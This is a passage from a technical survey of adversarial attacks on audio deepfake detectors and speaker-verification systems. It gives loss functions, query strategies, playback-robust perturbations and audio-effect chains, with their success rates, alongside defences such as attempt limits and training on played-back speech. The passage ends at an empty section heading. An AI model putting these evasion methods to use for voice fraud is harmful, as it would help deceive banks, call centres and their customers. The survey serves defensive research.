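An early attack of this kind on speech, described in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), targeted complete voice-authentication systems. Kassis and Hengartner assumed that a fake must pass a detector, a speaker-verification system, a check that the caller spoke the requested phrase, and a human listener if the victim later disputes the transaction. Earlier attacks had changed the spectrogram and then rebuilt the sound using the phase of the original recording. The mismatch between the two left new signs of machine processing for the detector to find.

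Kassis and Hengartner avoided this by carrying the gradient back through the feature extraction to the waveform itself. Their attack solves

minimise λ₁ · *L*_verification(*x*′, *y*) + λ₂ · *L*_detector(*x*′),

where *x*′ is the altered fake and *y* is one genuine recording of the victim. The first loss is low when a substitute verification system hears the same speaker in both recordings, and the second is low when a substitute detector accepts the fake. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance, and a perturbation budget protects the words and the sound quality. In the most successful configuration, 93.57% of the attacks worked on hidden systems trained on different data. The target detectors came from leading entries to the 2019 ASVspoof challenge, so the figure says little about today's products.

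Kassis and Hengartner also attacked over the telephone. The attacker calls from a computer, hears the phrase the caller must repeat to the automated system, generates it in the victim's voice and feeds the perturbed version into the call. Encoding and noise on the line can destroy a small perturbation, so they adapted the attack to withstand both. They describe it as the first targeted attack over a telephone network on a combined detection and verification system. The process took less than five seconds, fast enough for an automated call.

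An attacker can train a network to produce the perturbation instead of recomputing it for each clip. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator that alters a fake clip in one pass. It was trained to fool two substitute detectors, keep the clip close to the original waveform, preserve the transcript, and fool a discriminator, which is another network that learns to recognise altered clips. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of three detectors that were not used to build the attack, before and after it was applied. WaveFake is a collection of speech from several vocoders.

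| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | WaveFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 95.8 → 91.9 | 87.7 → 64.0 | 94.6 → 78.8 |
| ResNet | 99.1 → 85.9 | 98.2 → 62.9 | 99.7 → 63.5 |
| MS-ResNet | 94.7 → 84.5 | 94.8 → 90.5 | 99.1 → 89.2 |

The attack transferred, but it was much weaker than on one of its substitutes, whose accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 fell from 98.5% to 26.3%. The MS-ResNet row is doubtful evidence of transfer because Farooq and colleagues list that detector as both a substitute and a hidden target. None of the three targets uses a self-supervised speech model.

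The strongest transfer results for such models come from singing. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their attack, MARS, on 24 detectors of synthetic singing, which combined eight self-supervised speech models with three types of classifier. Without making any queries, MARS succeeded on 89.36% of fakes on average, ranging from 54.8% to 98.8% across the detectors. Ordinary projected gradient descent with the same budget averaged 49%, and the best of the other methods averaged 76%.

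MARS does not try to push the fake across a substitute's decision boundary. Instead it changes how speech models represent the recording internally. Let *z*_g(*x*) be the representation of the original fake in a general speech model, and *z*_d(*x*) its representation in a substitute that has learned to detect fakes. Both are lists of numbers scaled to length 1, so their dot products measure similarity. The attacker looks for an altered clip *x*′ that solves

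minimise −*z*_g(*x*′) · *z*_g(*x*) + γ · *z*_d(*x*′) · *z*_d(*x*).

The first term keeps the clip similar to the original in the general model, which mostly represents what the singer sings and how it sounds. The second term makes the clip dissimilar to the original in the detector, which also represents the traces of synthesis. The constant γ balances the two terms, and a value near 1 worked best.

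Before each update, MARS takes a trial step away from the general model's original representation and computes the gradient there. Liao and colleagues credit this trial step for much of the improvement, but their evidence is mixed. In one test, removing it lowered the success rate only from 86.7% to 85.7%, while a baseline without it did far worse.

MARS used wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM as substitutes, which were pretrained in different ways, and this pair worked better than two versions of WavLM. Adding a third substitute helped little, as Farooq and colleagues also found. Six of the 24 targets used the same speech models as the substitutes, but the other 18 still averaged 88.9%, so this overlap does not explain the high average. However, the substitutes and targets were trained on the same collection of songs, though on different parts of it, and this probably made transfer easier.

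Twenty listeners with a musical background heard nothing suspicious in 85% of the altered song clips, and in 75% of direct comparisons they could not tell the altered clip from the original fake. MARS hides the changes in the louder parts of the spectrum, and singing may conceal more than speech does because it has sustained notes and often an accompaniment.

### A case in which transfer was weak

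*MixedTruth* reports a much lower attack success rate for TruMix, its detector of synthetic speech and background sound. The attacker had an advantage because the substitute model was built on WavLM, which TruMix also uses in one branch, and was trained on the same data as TruMix. After twenty steps of projected gradient descent on the substitute, TruMix returned the attacker's chosen verdict in 12.58% of 4,000 attempts.

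| Type of clip | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Real speech, synthetic background | 0.90 |
| Synthetic speech, synthetic background | 0.90 |
| Synthetic speech, real background | 25.40 |
| Synthetic speech, no background | 23.10 |

Both of the near-zero rates are for clips with a synthetic background, which the attacker had to make TruMix accept as real. The substitute could hardly distinguish real backgrounds from synthetic ones (its EER was 38.6%), so its gradient held little useful information about them. TruMix also judges the background without using its WavLM branch, so a perturbation that exploits WavLM's weaknesses cannot directly change that judgment. The researchers also cite the substitute's focus on speech as a reason for the low rates. The other two rates, about one in four, apply to a fraudster who uses a cloned voice without a synthetic background.

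The remaining gap between TruMix and the singing detectors has several possible causes. The perturbation budget against TruMix was 0.002 per sample, a fifth of the one MARS used. Success against the singing detectors rose sharply as the budget grew from 0.001 to 0.005, and levelled off after 0.01. The attack on TruMix also used one substitute and a basic method, and had to make the detector give one particular verdict out of eight. TruMix's mixture of spectral and waveform evidence may also help, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the weaker attack.

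Only 1.13% of the attempts on TruMix both succeeded and met the researchers' standards for words, voice and sound quality, but this figure is probably too low. The speech recogniser got essentially none of the words right in clips with synthetic speech and a synthetic background. The added noise was on average 35 decibels quieter than the recording, which is unlikely to have made every word unrecognisable. The recogniser probably could not transcribe the speech over the background even before the attack, and those errors counted against the attack because the test compared the recogniser's output with the true transcript, not with its transcript of the unaltered clip.

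### Learning from the detector's answers

If the detector returns a score, an attacker can estimate its gradient without seeing its parameters. The attacker picks a random direction *u*, a list with one number per sample, and submits the clip with a small multiple σ of *u* first added and then subtracted. The difference between the two scores shows how fast the score rises in that direction:

[*b*(*x* + σ*u*) − *b*(*x* − σ*u*)] / 2σ ≈ *u* · ∇*b*(*x*).

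Measuring every sample of a four-second clip separately in this way would take 128,000 queries. Averaging over random directions takes fewer queries and gives a rougher estimate, which is often accurate enough for gradient ascent.

A verdict of "real" or "fake" gives an attacker much less information, because most small changes to the audio don't affect it. HopSkipJump, the attack that *MixedTruth* used, can still work with only this verdict. It starts with audio that already gets the desired verdict, however bad it sounds, then mixes it with the fake and repeatedly halves the interval between the two to find the boundary where the verdict changes. It tries random changes around that point to estimate the boundary's direction, uses the estimate to find a passing version closer to the fake, and repeats the process.

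The table shows the results for 2,000 clips. A clip counted as usable if it got the chosen verdict, scored at least 80% for both the words and the voice, and had noise at least 20 decibels quieter than the recording.

| Queries per clip | Chosen verdict (%) | Average signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | Usable clips (%) | Usable clips, synthetic speech alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | −1.2 | 0.13 | 0 |
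| 1,000 | 100 | 4.0 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 99.8 | 9.0 | 9.75 | 0.5 |

After 100 queries, the attacker has little more than noise that TruMix classifies as genuine. Further queries slowly bring the sound closer to the original fake, but 5,000 queries with four-second clips would mean submitting more than five hours of audio for each finished clip. The word scores have the same weakness as in the transfer test, but the noise would be obvious at 9 decibels.

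*Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) needed far fewer queries because it searched over three numbers instead of thousands of samples. SMIA changes only the quiet parts of the spectrogram. One number sets how quiet a part must be, and the other two control how likely the attack is to alter it. SMIA silences the chosen parts, fills them in from louder neighbours, or does both. It tries each of these three methods up to 100 times, so it makes at most 300 queries, and it stops as soon as a clip passes.

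SMIA got fakes from ASVspoof 2019 past the raw-waveform detectors RawNet2 in 96.3% of cases, RawGAT-ST in 95% and RawPC-Darts in 87%. Success was usually lower when the clips also had to pass speaker verification, and it depended heavily on the verification system. With X-Vectors, the rates for the three detectors were 97%, 93% and 82%. With DeepSpeaker they were 59%, 71% and 30%, because changes strong enough to fool the detector also damaged the voiceprint. SMIA also passed Microsoft's commercial speaker-verification service 98% of the time, but that test did not measure detection of synthetic speech.

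These detectors are old, and none uses a self-supervised model. Kamel and colleagues also do not report how many of their unmodified fakes passed. This matters most for their second test, in which SMIA passed RawNet2 and X-Vectors together 100% of the time. The fakes in that test came from Fish Speech, a recent voice cloner, and RawNet2 often fails on unfamiliar fakes without any attack.

### How a service can raise the cost

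If a service hides its scores, the attacker cannot estimate the gradient directly and must use a slower search such as HopSkipJump. Hiding scores does much less against SMIA. When SMIA receives only pass or fail, every failed trial gives the same result and the first success ends the search, so it does little better than trying settings at random. But if a random setting passes often enough, 300 attempts will find one. Kamel and colleagues designed SMIA to work with either scores or pass/fail answers but do not report separate success rates, so we cannot tell from their results how much hiding the scores would help.

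Limiting the number of attempts helps more. Suppose that each random setting has a 2% chance of passing. An attacker with 300 attempts has a 99.8% chance of succeeding, but one with three attempts has only a 6% chance. A bank that locks an account after three failures would limit the risk to each customer in this way, but an attacker who has cloned the voices of 100 customers and makes three attempts on each account can still expect to get into about six. The bank therefore also needs to watch for failures spread over many accounts.

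A bank can go further and hide the detector's verdict from the caller by letting a suspicious call continue, then ringing the customer back before moving any money. A platform that removes or labels fake recordings cannot hide the verdict so easily, because the uploader sees the outcome. Secrecy at the bank also does not help if the vendor sells the same detector to the public, since the attacker can open an account with the vendor and test clips. Vendors can make this harder by checking who their customers are and looking for accounts that submit many near-copies of one recording.

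None of these measures stops a transfer attack, because the attacker does not contact the service until the clip is finished. But they limit an attacker who prepares dozens of versions on different substitutes and needs to find out which one passes. Against the face-image detectors, average success rates were 7% or 20%, while an attacker who knew which version would pass could have reached at most 64%.

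## Playing the sound through the air

A fraudster who controls the phone's software can feed a fake directly into a call. Others have to play it from a loudspeaker beside a microphone, so the detector receives a re-recorded copy. Playback can destroy a perturbation that the attacker computed sample by sample, but it can help the attacker by hiding the traces of synthesis in an unperturbed fake.

### What a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone do

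If a loudspeaker plays a single click, a microphone in the same room records the click and then many fainter copies that have bounced off the walls and furniture. This recording is the room impulse response, a list of numbers *h*. Each sample of speech acts like a small click, so the microphone records approximately

*y*[*i*] = *h*[0]·*x*[*i*] + *h*[1]·*x*[*i*−1] + *h*[2]·*x*[*i*−2] + … + *n*[*i*],

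where *x* is the sound played and *n* is background noise. Without the noise, the sum is the convolution *h* ∗ *x*, the same operation as the filter in the Malafide attack. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) uses this model, which treats the room as a linear system that does not change over time.

Sound takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel half a metre, or 23 samples at 16,000 samples per second. An echo whose path is three metres longer arrives 140 samples later. If the echoes take half a second to fade by 60 decibels (the reverberation time), each recorded sample mixes about 8,000 of the samples played. The direct-to-reverberant ratio is the energy that arrives straight from the loudspeaker divided by the energy of the echoes, and it falls as the microphone moves away.

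The devices shape the sound too. In *ReplayFactor*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) played one synthetic sentence through two loudspeakers and recorded both versions on the same phone. Both loudspeakers weakened the frequencies above 4 kHz, but in different patterns. The convolution model leaves out some effects. A small loudspeaker at high volume distorts the sound, adding frequencies the original did not contain, and the attacker cannot predict exactly when the recorder will start.

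### Playback hides the traces of synthesis

The ReplayDF collection is for testing playback without any computed perturbation. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played and recorded genuine and synthetic speech with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The speech was in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish, and the fakes were generated with Bark, VITS and two versions of XTTS. The team recorded 240 genuine clips and 240 fakes with each combination, for a total of 52,320 recordings lasting 132.5 hours.

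Six publicly available detectors all did worse on the recordings than on the original files. The EER of the best, wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, rose from 10.6% to 24.8%. Müller and colleagues then retrained this detector on five different collections of speech. The best version had an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the recordings. The table gives the percentage of clips that it classified correctly at a fixed threshold. The last column is for a version whose training data included simulated playback.

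| Source of the clip | Original file | Played back | Played back, trained with impulse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6 | 40.7 | 56.9 |
| VITS | 82.2 | 53.4 | 65.8 |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0 | 66.3 | 76.2 |
| XTTS v2 | 100.0 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| Genuine speech | 98.3 | 97.7 | 98.6 |

The detector caught an average of 91% of the fakes before playback and 55% afterwards. It still recognised nearly all the genuine speech, so a bank that monitored only false alarms would not notice the drop.

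Müller and colleagues conclude that playback removes traces the detector relies on, because noise alone did not reproduce the loss. When they added three kinds of noise, 15 to 40 decibels quieter than the speech, to the original files, the detection rate for each generator changed by between −2.3 and +3.1 percentage points. Lower-quality recordings also tended to be harder to classify, although the correlation was moderate (0.42 with listeners' ratings and 0.51 with an automatic quality score).

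However, the direction of the error depends on the training data. Detectors trained on older collections such as ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild tended to label all the recordings as fake, including genuine ones. In those collections, fake and genuine clips differ in their background noise, and the detectors had apparently learned to treat poor sound as a sign of forgery. An attacker gains nothing by playing a fake to such a detector, but the detector's operator gets many false alarms.

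For the last column of the table, Müller and colleagues convolved the training speech with room impulse responses, which lowered the EER on the recordings from 18.2% to about 11%. The impulse responses came from ReplayDF, so training and test covered the same rooms and devices. A real defender would not know the fraudster's room or loudspeaker, so 11% is probably optimistic.

In *Room Impulse Responses help attackers to evade Deep Fake Detection*, Luong, Truong and colleagues (2024) simulated playback by convolving only the fakes from ASVspoof 2021 with 30 recorded impulse responses. The EER of wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST rose from 2.3% to 4.0%, and that of a similar detector with a different classifier from 2.8% to 5.9%. Training the first detector with 234 recorded impulse responses raised its EER on the reverberant fakes to 8.3%, probably because it had overfitted to those rooms. Luong and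 colleagues then made 117,000 artificial responses by varying the reverberation time and direct-to-reverberant ratio of the recorded ones. Training with these lowered the EER to 2.5% and also improved results on the original clips. Room echo alone raised error rates much less here than real playback did in ReplayDF, which suggests that the devices matter too, though the two experiments used different detectors and fakes.

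### Training on real playback

Developers can also train on speech that has actually been played through loudspeakers. Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) built the EchoFake dataset for this purpose. It has 126 hours of speech from 13,005 speakers and 11 generators, about half of it played back. Detectors trained on earlier collections had an average EER of 48% on its hardest test set, close to guessing. But EchoFake labels genuine speech played through a loudspeaker as fake, while ReplayDF labels it as genuine. Such recordings make up a third of the "fakes" in EchoFake's test set, so a perfect detector of synthesis that ignored playback would have an EER of 25%. The labelling therefore accounts for much of the 48%.

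After training on EchoFake, wav2vec 2.0 had an EER of 0.27% on familiar generators and devices. With new generators, new devices and a new room, the EER was 11.9%. At the equal-error threshold, the detector flagged 97% of the played-back fakes but only 68% of the played-back genuine speech. It therefore detected synthetic voices played through a loudspeaker better than the EER suggests, and mainly struggled to tell whether a human voice had been played through one.

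He and colleagues built a detector that judges separately whether a voice is human and whether it has been played through a loudspeaker. Its EER on the same EchoFake test was 3.1%, compared with 7.3% for the underlying network alone. The improvement did not carry over well to ReplayDF, where its F1 score for played-back fakes, which combines the share it found with the share of its findings that were correct, was only 40%.

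They also recorded 184,954 Chinese fakes from 22 generators through nine loudspeakers, using eight phones and two pairs of smart glasses. A public detector caught 55% of these. Their own detector, trained on about 400,000 clips that included some of the recordings, identified 85% as played-back fakes. The rate was 97% for unfamiliar generators, 83% for unfamiliar devices and 74% when both were unfamiliar, so a new loudspeaker or phone reduced detection more than a new generator did. An ordinary network trained on the same data reached 84% overall, so nearly all the improvement came from the data. The test contained no genuine speech, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate.

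The closest approximation to a fraudulent call comes from Microsoft's *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 80 people acted out calls to a call centre, some as themselves and some using cloned voices, with their own choice of speech generator. Participants either fed the fakes into the phone electronically or played them from a loudspeaker. At a threshold that flagged 1% of genuine clips, the best detector overall missed 11.8% of the fed-in fakes and 23.7% of the played-back ones. The detector worked on audio sampled at 8 kHz, which contains nothing above 4 kHz, so the loudspeakers must also have hidden traces at lower frequencies.

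In the same experiment, adding 70,000 clips that had passed through real phone calls to the training data generally helped more on these calls than adding about 480,000 clips made partly with vocoders. A network with 3.6 million parameters, trained on all the data, beat networks with 317 million parameters trained only on ordinary collections.

A bank can also treat the sound of a loudspeaker as a warning, whether or not the voice is synthetic, because customers normally speak straight into the phone. Newsrooms cannot do this, because many genuine recordings include sound from a television or a public-address system.

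### Perturbations that survive the air

In the section on gradient methods, the attacker moved the linear detector's score by 1.28 by giving the change to each sample the same sign as that sample's weight. If the recording starts one sample late, each change is multiplied by the neighbouring sample's weight instead. If the signs of the weights are random, most of the contributions then cancel, and the score moves by only about 0.005. Real detectors are much less sensitive to small shifts than this invented one, but echoes and loudspeakers also alter the perturbation.

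An attacker can prepare for this by including playback in the optimisation. The method, expectation over transformation, comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used it to make altered images keep working when the camera angle changes. Applied to sound, it solves

maximise E[*b*(*h* ∗ (*x* + δ) + *n*)] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where *b* is the bona fide score and E is the average over randomly chosen impulse responses *h* and noise *n*. At each step the attacker draws a few rooms at random, computes the gradient through each simulated playback, and follows the average. The perturbation that results need not be the best for any single room. The 2017 method also measures the size of the change after the transformation, so that the limit applies to what an observer would actually perceive.

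The rooms can be real or simulated. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) averages over impulse responses recorded in many places and limits the perturbation to 1 to 4 kHz, which ordinary devices reproduce. *Adversarial Music* (2019) computes the echoes from the dimensions of an imaginary room. To handle variation in timing, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) convolves eight copies of the attacked clip with different impulse responses, starts each at a random offset, and keeps the version that works for most of them. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which aims to stop speech recognisers from transcribing private conversations, uses 615 measured responses.

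The attacker can also play the perturbation by itself while a person speaks. In *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021), a laptop played the perturbation beside an impostor speaking in a meeting room, and the speaker-verification system accepted every attempt. The impostor's voice never passes through a loudspeaker, which helps the attacker because replay detectors rejected played-back attacks more easily. The method is little use with a cloned voice, which has to come from a loudspeaker.

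### Learning to imitate playback

Impulse responses do not capture a loudspeaker's distortion, and the attacker may have to measure them again for each room. A neural replay simulator instead learns the effect of playback from examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Initial Investigation of Neural Replay Simulator for Over-the-Air Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a network on 39,000 clips paired with recordings of their playback, so that it predicts how a clean clip will sound after playback. The attacker freezes this simulator, *F*, places it in front of the target, and uses projected gradient descent to adjust the waveform *x* according to the gradient of the target's score for *F*(*x*).

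The attacks targeted four speaker-verification systems and succeeded if a system accepted one person's altered speech as another's. The table gives average success rates in per cent after real playback.

| Attack | On the system used to compute it | On other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Without the simulator | 53.3 | 12.3 |
| Through the simulator | 56.4 | 11.6 |
| Alternating between the two | 73.6 | 14.0 |

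The simulator helped little by itself. The alternating attack, which continues until the clip passes both directly and through the simulator, did much better on the system it was computed on but hardly better on others. All the attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, so the basic attack's clips only just passed as files, and playback could easily push them back across the threshold. The alternating attack may have done better simply because meeting two conditions carried its clips further past the threshold. The experiment also used one loudspeaker and one microphone in a soundproof studio, which suited a simulator that had learned the sound of particular devices.

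*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to three loudspeakers and three phones, again in a soundproof studio. Its dataset, AdvSV 2.0, has 629,735 attacked clips, or about 800 hours, all of them human speech altered to attack speaker verification. Before playback, attacks with full access succeeded every time. After playback, three of the four systems still accepted practically all of them, but success against RawNet3, which works on the raw waveform, dropped to 33.5%. The simulator raised it to 66.9%. For attacks computed on three systems and tested on a fourth, the simulator raised the success rate from 57.8% to 75.8% in one case and from 79.5% to 80.8% in the other.

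The published algorithm for this version uses the simulator to prepare the starting clip and decide when to stop, but computes the gradient from the verification system alone. Some of its benefit may again come from running for longer. Wang and colleagues attribute RawNet3's behaviour to the features it learns from the waveform, which playback disturbs more than the hand-designed features of the other three. The detectors RawNet2 and AASIST also work on the raw waveform, so perturbations against them may be similarly fragile, but the experiment did not include them.

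The two studies also differ on how much playback weakens an attack. Li and colleagues found that playback cut the success rate against ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verification network, from 100% to 67%, while Wang and colleagues found no loss against the same design. The microphone was half a metre away in the first study and 30 centimetres in the second, and the speech came from different collections, but neither study isolates the cause. Kamel and colleagues' survey lists two other attacks on speaker verification that succeeded 98% and 95% of the time as files and 50% of the time after playback.

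### Little evidence on detectors of synthetic speech

Nearly all these perturbations targeted speaker verification or speech recognition. Few researchers have played computed perturbations through the air to a detector of synthetic speech. The recent tests by Delgado, He and their colleagues used real playback, but the fakes had not been optimised against the detectors. Kamel and colleagues describe one earlier exception, a 2023 attack by Kassis and others that used signal processing to pass both speaker verification and detection. It worked less well on detectors built on wav2vec 2.0. It also assumes the attacker can feed sound into a call from a modified phone, so it is weak evidence about playback through loudspeakers.

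A speech-recognition experiment from 2026 shows that an attack can survive playback without any model of the room. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, did not add noise to the waveform. They converted each clip into the internal representation of WavLM, changed that representation slightly, and rebuilt the sound with a vocoder:

*x*′ = *V*(*E*(*x*) + δ),

where *E* is WavLM, *V* is the vocoder, and δ is at most a tenth of the size of *E*(*x*). They chose δ to make a small public speech recogniser fail. They then played 100 English sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker, recorded them on smartphones, and passed the recordings to a recogniser. The word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, was 7.45% for the unaltered sentences and 78.23% for the altered ones. People who transcribed altered clips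 from the digital part of the study had a word error rate of only 5.47%.

Playback did not remove the effect, perhaps because the changes altered broader features of the speech than a sample-by-sample perturbation does. But the result may not carry over to detectors, because any wrong transcript counts as a success against a recogniser, while a fraudster needs the detector to classify the clip as genuine. The method also passes every clip through a vocoder, which leaves traces that detectors look for, so the altered speech might be easier to flag as synthetic. The experiment was small and took place in one indoor setting, and Liao and colleagues call it preliminary.

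### Detecting attacked recordings

A defender can look for the attack itself. One existing method for speaker verification passes each clip through a vocoder, which tends to remove perturbations, and checks whether the verification score changes sharply. This works best when the attacker computed the perturbation on the same verification system that the defender uses. Wang and colleagues avoid this requirement with a method called CODA-OCC, which learns only from genuine speech. In its simplest form, it finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the genuine clips, by solving

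minimise *R*² + (1/*n*) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(*x*ᵢ) − *c*‖² − *R*²),

where φ(*x*ᵢ) is a list of numbers that describes clip *i*, *c* is the centre of the sphere and *R* is its radius. The sum penalises genuine clips that lie outside. The detector then flags any new clip whose distance from the centre exceeds *R*.

This simple version had an EER of 37.4%. Wang and colleagues had fitted the sphere to audiobooks, and it excluded 65.7% of the genuine clips from YouTube. They improved it by fitting separate spheres to different layers of wav2vec 2.0 and by aligning the audiobook speech with other YouTube speech during training. The EER fell to 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for the vocoder method. The improved version still flagged 19.9% of the genuine YouTube clips, far too many for a service that receives ordinary recordings, compared with 2.6% of the audiobook clips.

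The detector may also have been responding partly to playback rather than to the perturbations, because about 93% of the clips in AdvSV 2.0 had passed through a loudspeaker in the studio, but none of the genuine clips had. A fair test would include genuine speech played through the same loudspeakers and attackers who know how the detector works.

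## Ordinary processing, changed wording and retrained generators

Researchers usually limit how much a computed perturbation can change each sample of a recording. Speeding the recording up by 5% exceeds such a limit, even if listeners notice nothing. The new waveform soon stops lining up with the old one, and the difference between them then has about twice the energy of either. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the typical change is about 0.07 per sample, 35 times the budget in the attack on TruMix. A detector that withstands every change within the limit may therefore still fail on a slightly faster copy. Attackers can also change the words that the generator reads, or retrain the generator, and then there is no original waveform to measure the change from.

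### Everyday audio effects

For *DeePen*, Müller and colleagues applied 17 common audio effects to genuine and synthetic speech, choosing the strength of each at random without consulting any detector. Half of the speech came from ASVspoof 2019 and half from MLAAD, which has newer fakes from more than 55 text-to-speech systems. They tested six open-source detectors and several commercial ones from unnamed vendors. The table gives the percentage of MLAAD clips that three commercial products classified correctly, with each figure based on about 100 clips.

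| Effect | Fakes caught: I | II | III | Genuine clips passed: I | II | III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| High-pass filter | 13 | 81 | 48 | 97 | 91 | 60 |
| Background music | 59 | 83 | 54 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| MP3 compression | 93 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 87 | 44 |
| Echo | 98 | 90 | 99 | 42 | 96 | 2 |
| Pitch shift | 77 | 99 | 100 | 35 | 13 | 8 |
| Change of speed | 69 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 6 | 2 |

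The high-pass filter, which removes low frequencies, hid fakes best. Its cutoff lay between 2 and 4 kHz, so it removed most of the voice's energy and left a tinny sound. Müller and colleagues did not test whether listeners could still follow the words or recognise the speaker. They point out that poor sound can make a fake more believable, for instance if the attacker presents it as a secret recording. But a telephone line carries little above 3.4 kHz, so a caller who used the highest cutoffs would be almost inaudible.

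Changing pitch or speed mostly had the opposite effect and made genuine speech look fake. Müller and colleagues suggest that the detectors react to altered pitch. Another possible reason is that the software they used changes both pitch and speed by splitting the sound into frequencies and rebuilding it with adjusted phases. A vocoder also has to construct phases, so the processed human voice may acquire similar traces.

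Adding up to two seconds of silence to the start of the MLAAD fakes also weakened the open-source detectors. The share that wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST caught fell from 87% to 17%. In some older training collections, the length of the silences differs between genuine and fake clips, and the detectors may have learned this difference instead of the traces of synthesis. The three commercial products still caught at least 87% of these fakes.

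### What retraining fixed, and what it broke

Müller and colleagues then retrained a detector combining wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST on clips treated with all 17 effects. Its average accuracy on treated and untreated ASVspoof 2019 clips rose from 82.0% to 94.9%. Most of the gain came from classifying genuine speech more accurately, and for some effects the detector became much worse at catching fakes. The table gives percentages before and after retraining.

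| Effect | Genuine clips passed | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 → 100 | 99.2 → 98.2 |
| Echo | 20.0 → 96.8 | 99.8 → 90.4 |
| High-pass filter | 2.0 → 97.2 | 99.6 → 74.2 |
| Change of speed | 3.0 → 94.8 | 100 → 74.2 |
| Pitch shift | 11.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 65.2 |

Before retraining, the detector labelled nearly every pitch-shifted clip fake, including genuine ones, so shifting the pitch didn't help a fraudster. After retraining, about one in three pitch-shifted fakes got past it. A bank might still prefer the original detector, since few customers call with an altered pitch, but a newsroom that receives edited recordings could not use the original. The retrained detector also had an advantage in the tests, which used only effects it had trained on. Training on nine of the 17 effects worked almost as well as training on all of them, which is some evidence that the benefit extends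 to unfamiliar effects.

Broader training data help more. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organisers put 102,726 clips in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese through random sequences of trimming, echo, background music, compression and other processing. The fakes came from ten current generators. The best team had an EER of 5.10%, compared with 42.6% for a version of wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019. The best entrants therefore coped fairly well with random processing, but the organisers did not search for sequences that would fool a particular entrant.

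The neural codecs inside some speech generators can also compress ordinary calls to save bandwidth. Detectors that learn to treat a codec's traces as a sign of forgery may therefore flag genuine speech that has only been compressed. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) passed genuine and fake speech through seven neural codecs. The EER of one large detector, whose training data used such compressed speech as examples of fakes, rose from 1.0% on one collection to an average of 51.2%. The average across existing detectors was 28.67%. Training a detector to represent each clip the same way before and after compression reduced the average EER to 12.77%.

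Different codecs cause different detection errors. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* that two codecs at low bitrates mainly made real speech harder to recognise as genuine, while a third did more to hide fakes. An attacker who can choose the codec can pick one that causes the error they want.

### Searching for the worst combination

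*DeePen* applied one effect at a time. Resemble AI, which sells both voice cloning and a detector, has automated the search for damaging combinations. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes a program that has 35 types of effect in about 110 settings and needs only the detector's score.

The program uses breadth-first search: it applies every setting to every clip, keeps the settings that move the score furthest, extends each of these with every compatible setting, and repeats. Without discarding the weaker results, it would have to try 110³, or about 1.3 million, three-step chains for each clip. To limit damage to the speech, it also rejects any chain unless a speech recogniser makes errors on fewer than 15% of the words and the similarity between the speaker's voiceprints before and after is above 0.80, where 1 means identical.

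Resemble AI ran the search on its own production detector with four genuine and four synthetic clips. Of 17,405 chains, 72% failed the quality checks, which left 4,847. The 100 chains that moved the score most all made genuine speech look synthetic. Adding artificial reverberation to one genuine clip and then compressing it with Opus, a common codec for internet calls, moved its score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

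Some effects seemed stronger in combination. In one chain, simulated room echo raised the synthetic score by 0.16, automatic volume control by 0.13 and MP3 compression by 0.51. Müller and colleagues conclude that the volume control prepared the signal for the MP3 step. But scores between 0 and 1 usually change fastest near the middle of the scale, so MP3 compression may have had a larger effect only because the first two steps had already moved the clip's score towards the middle.

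The program's second method, Q-learning, is meant to find longer chains without trying them all. It keeps a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), each of which estimates how far the score will eventually move if effect *a* follows effect *s*. After each trial, it updates the table:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η [*r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the change in score that *a* caused, the learning rate η controls how much one trial counts, *s*′ is the new state, in which *a* is the latest effect, and the maximum is over the effects *a*′ that could come next. An effect that does little by itself can therefore get a high value if it often precedes a large shift. The table has only 1,260 entries because it records only the latest effect, so the program cannot learn that a result depends on the two effects before it. Müller and colleagues have not yet published any results for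 this method.

The findings are useful evidence of the detector's faults, since a vendor has little reason to exaggerate them. They are much weaker evidence of how well it stops fraud, because eight clips are too few to estimate an error rate, and ranking chains by how far they move the score does not show how many fakes crossed the threshold. Resemble AI says it adds the worst chains to the training data and repeats the search, but it gives no before-and-after figures.

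### Changing only the words

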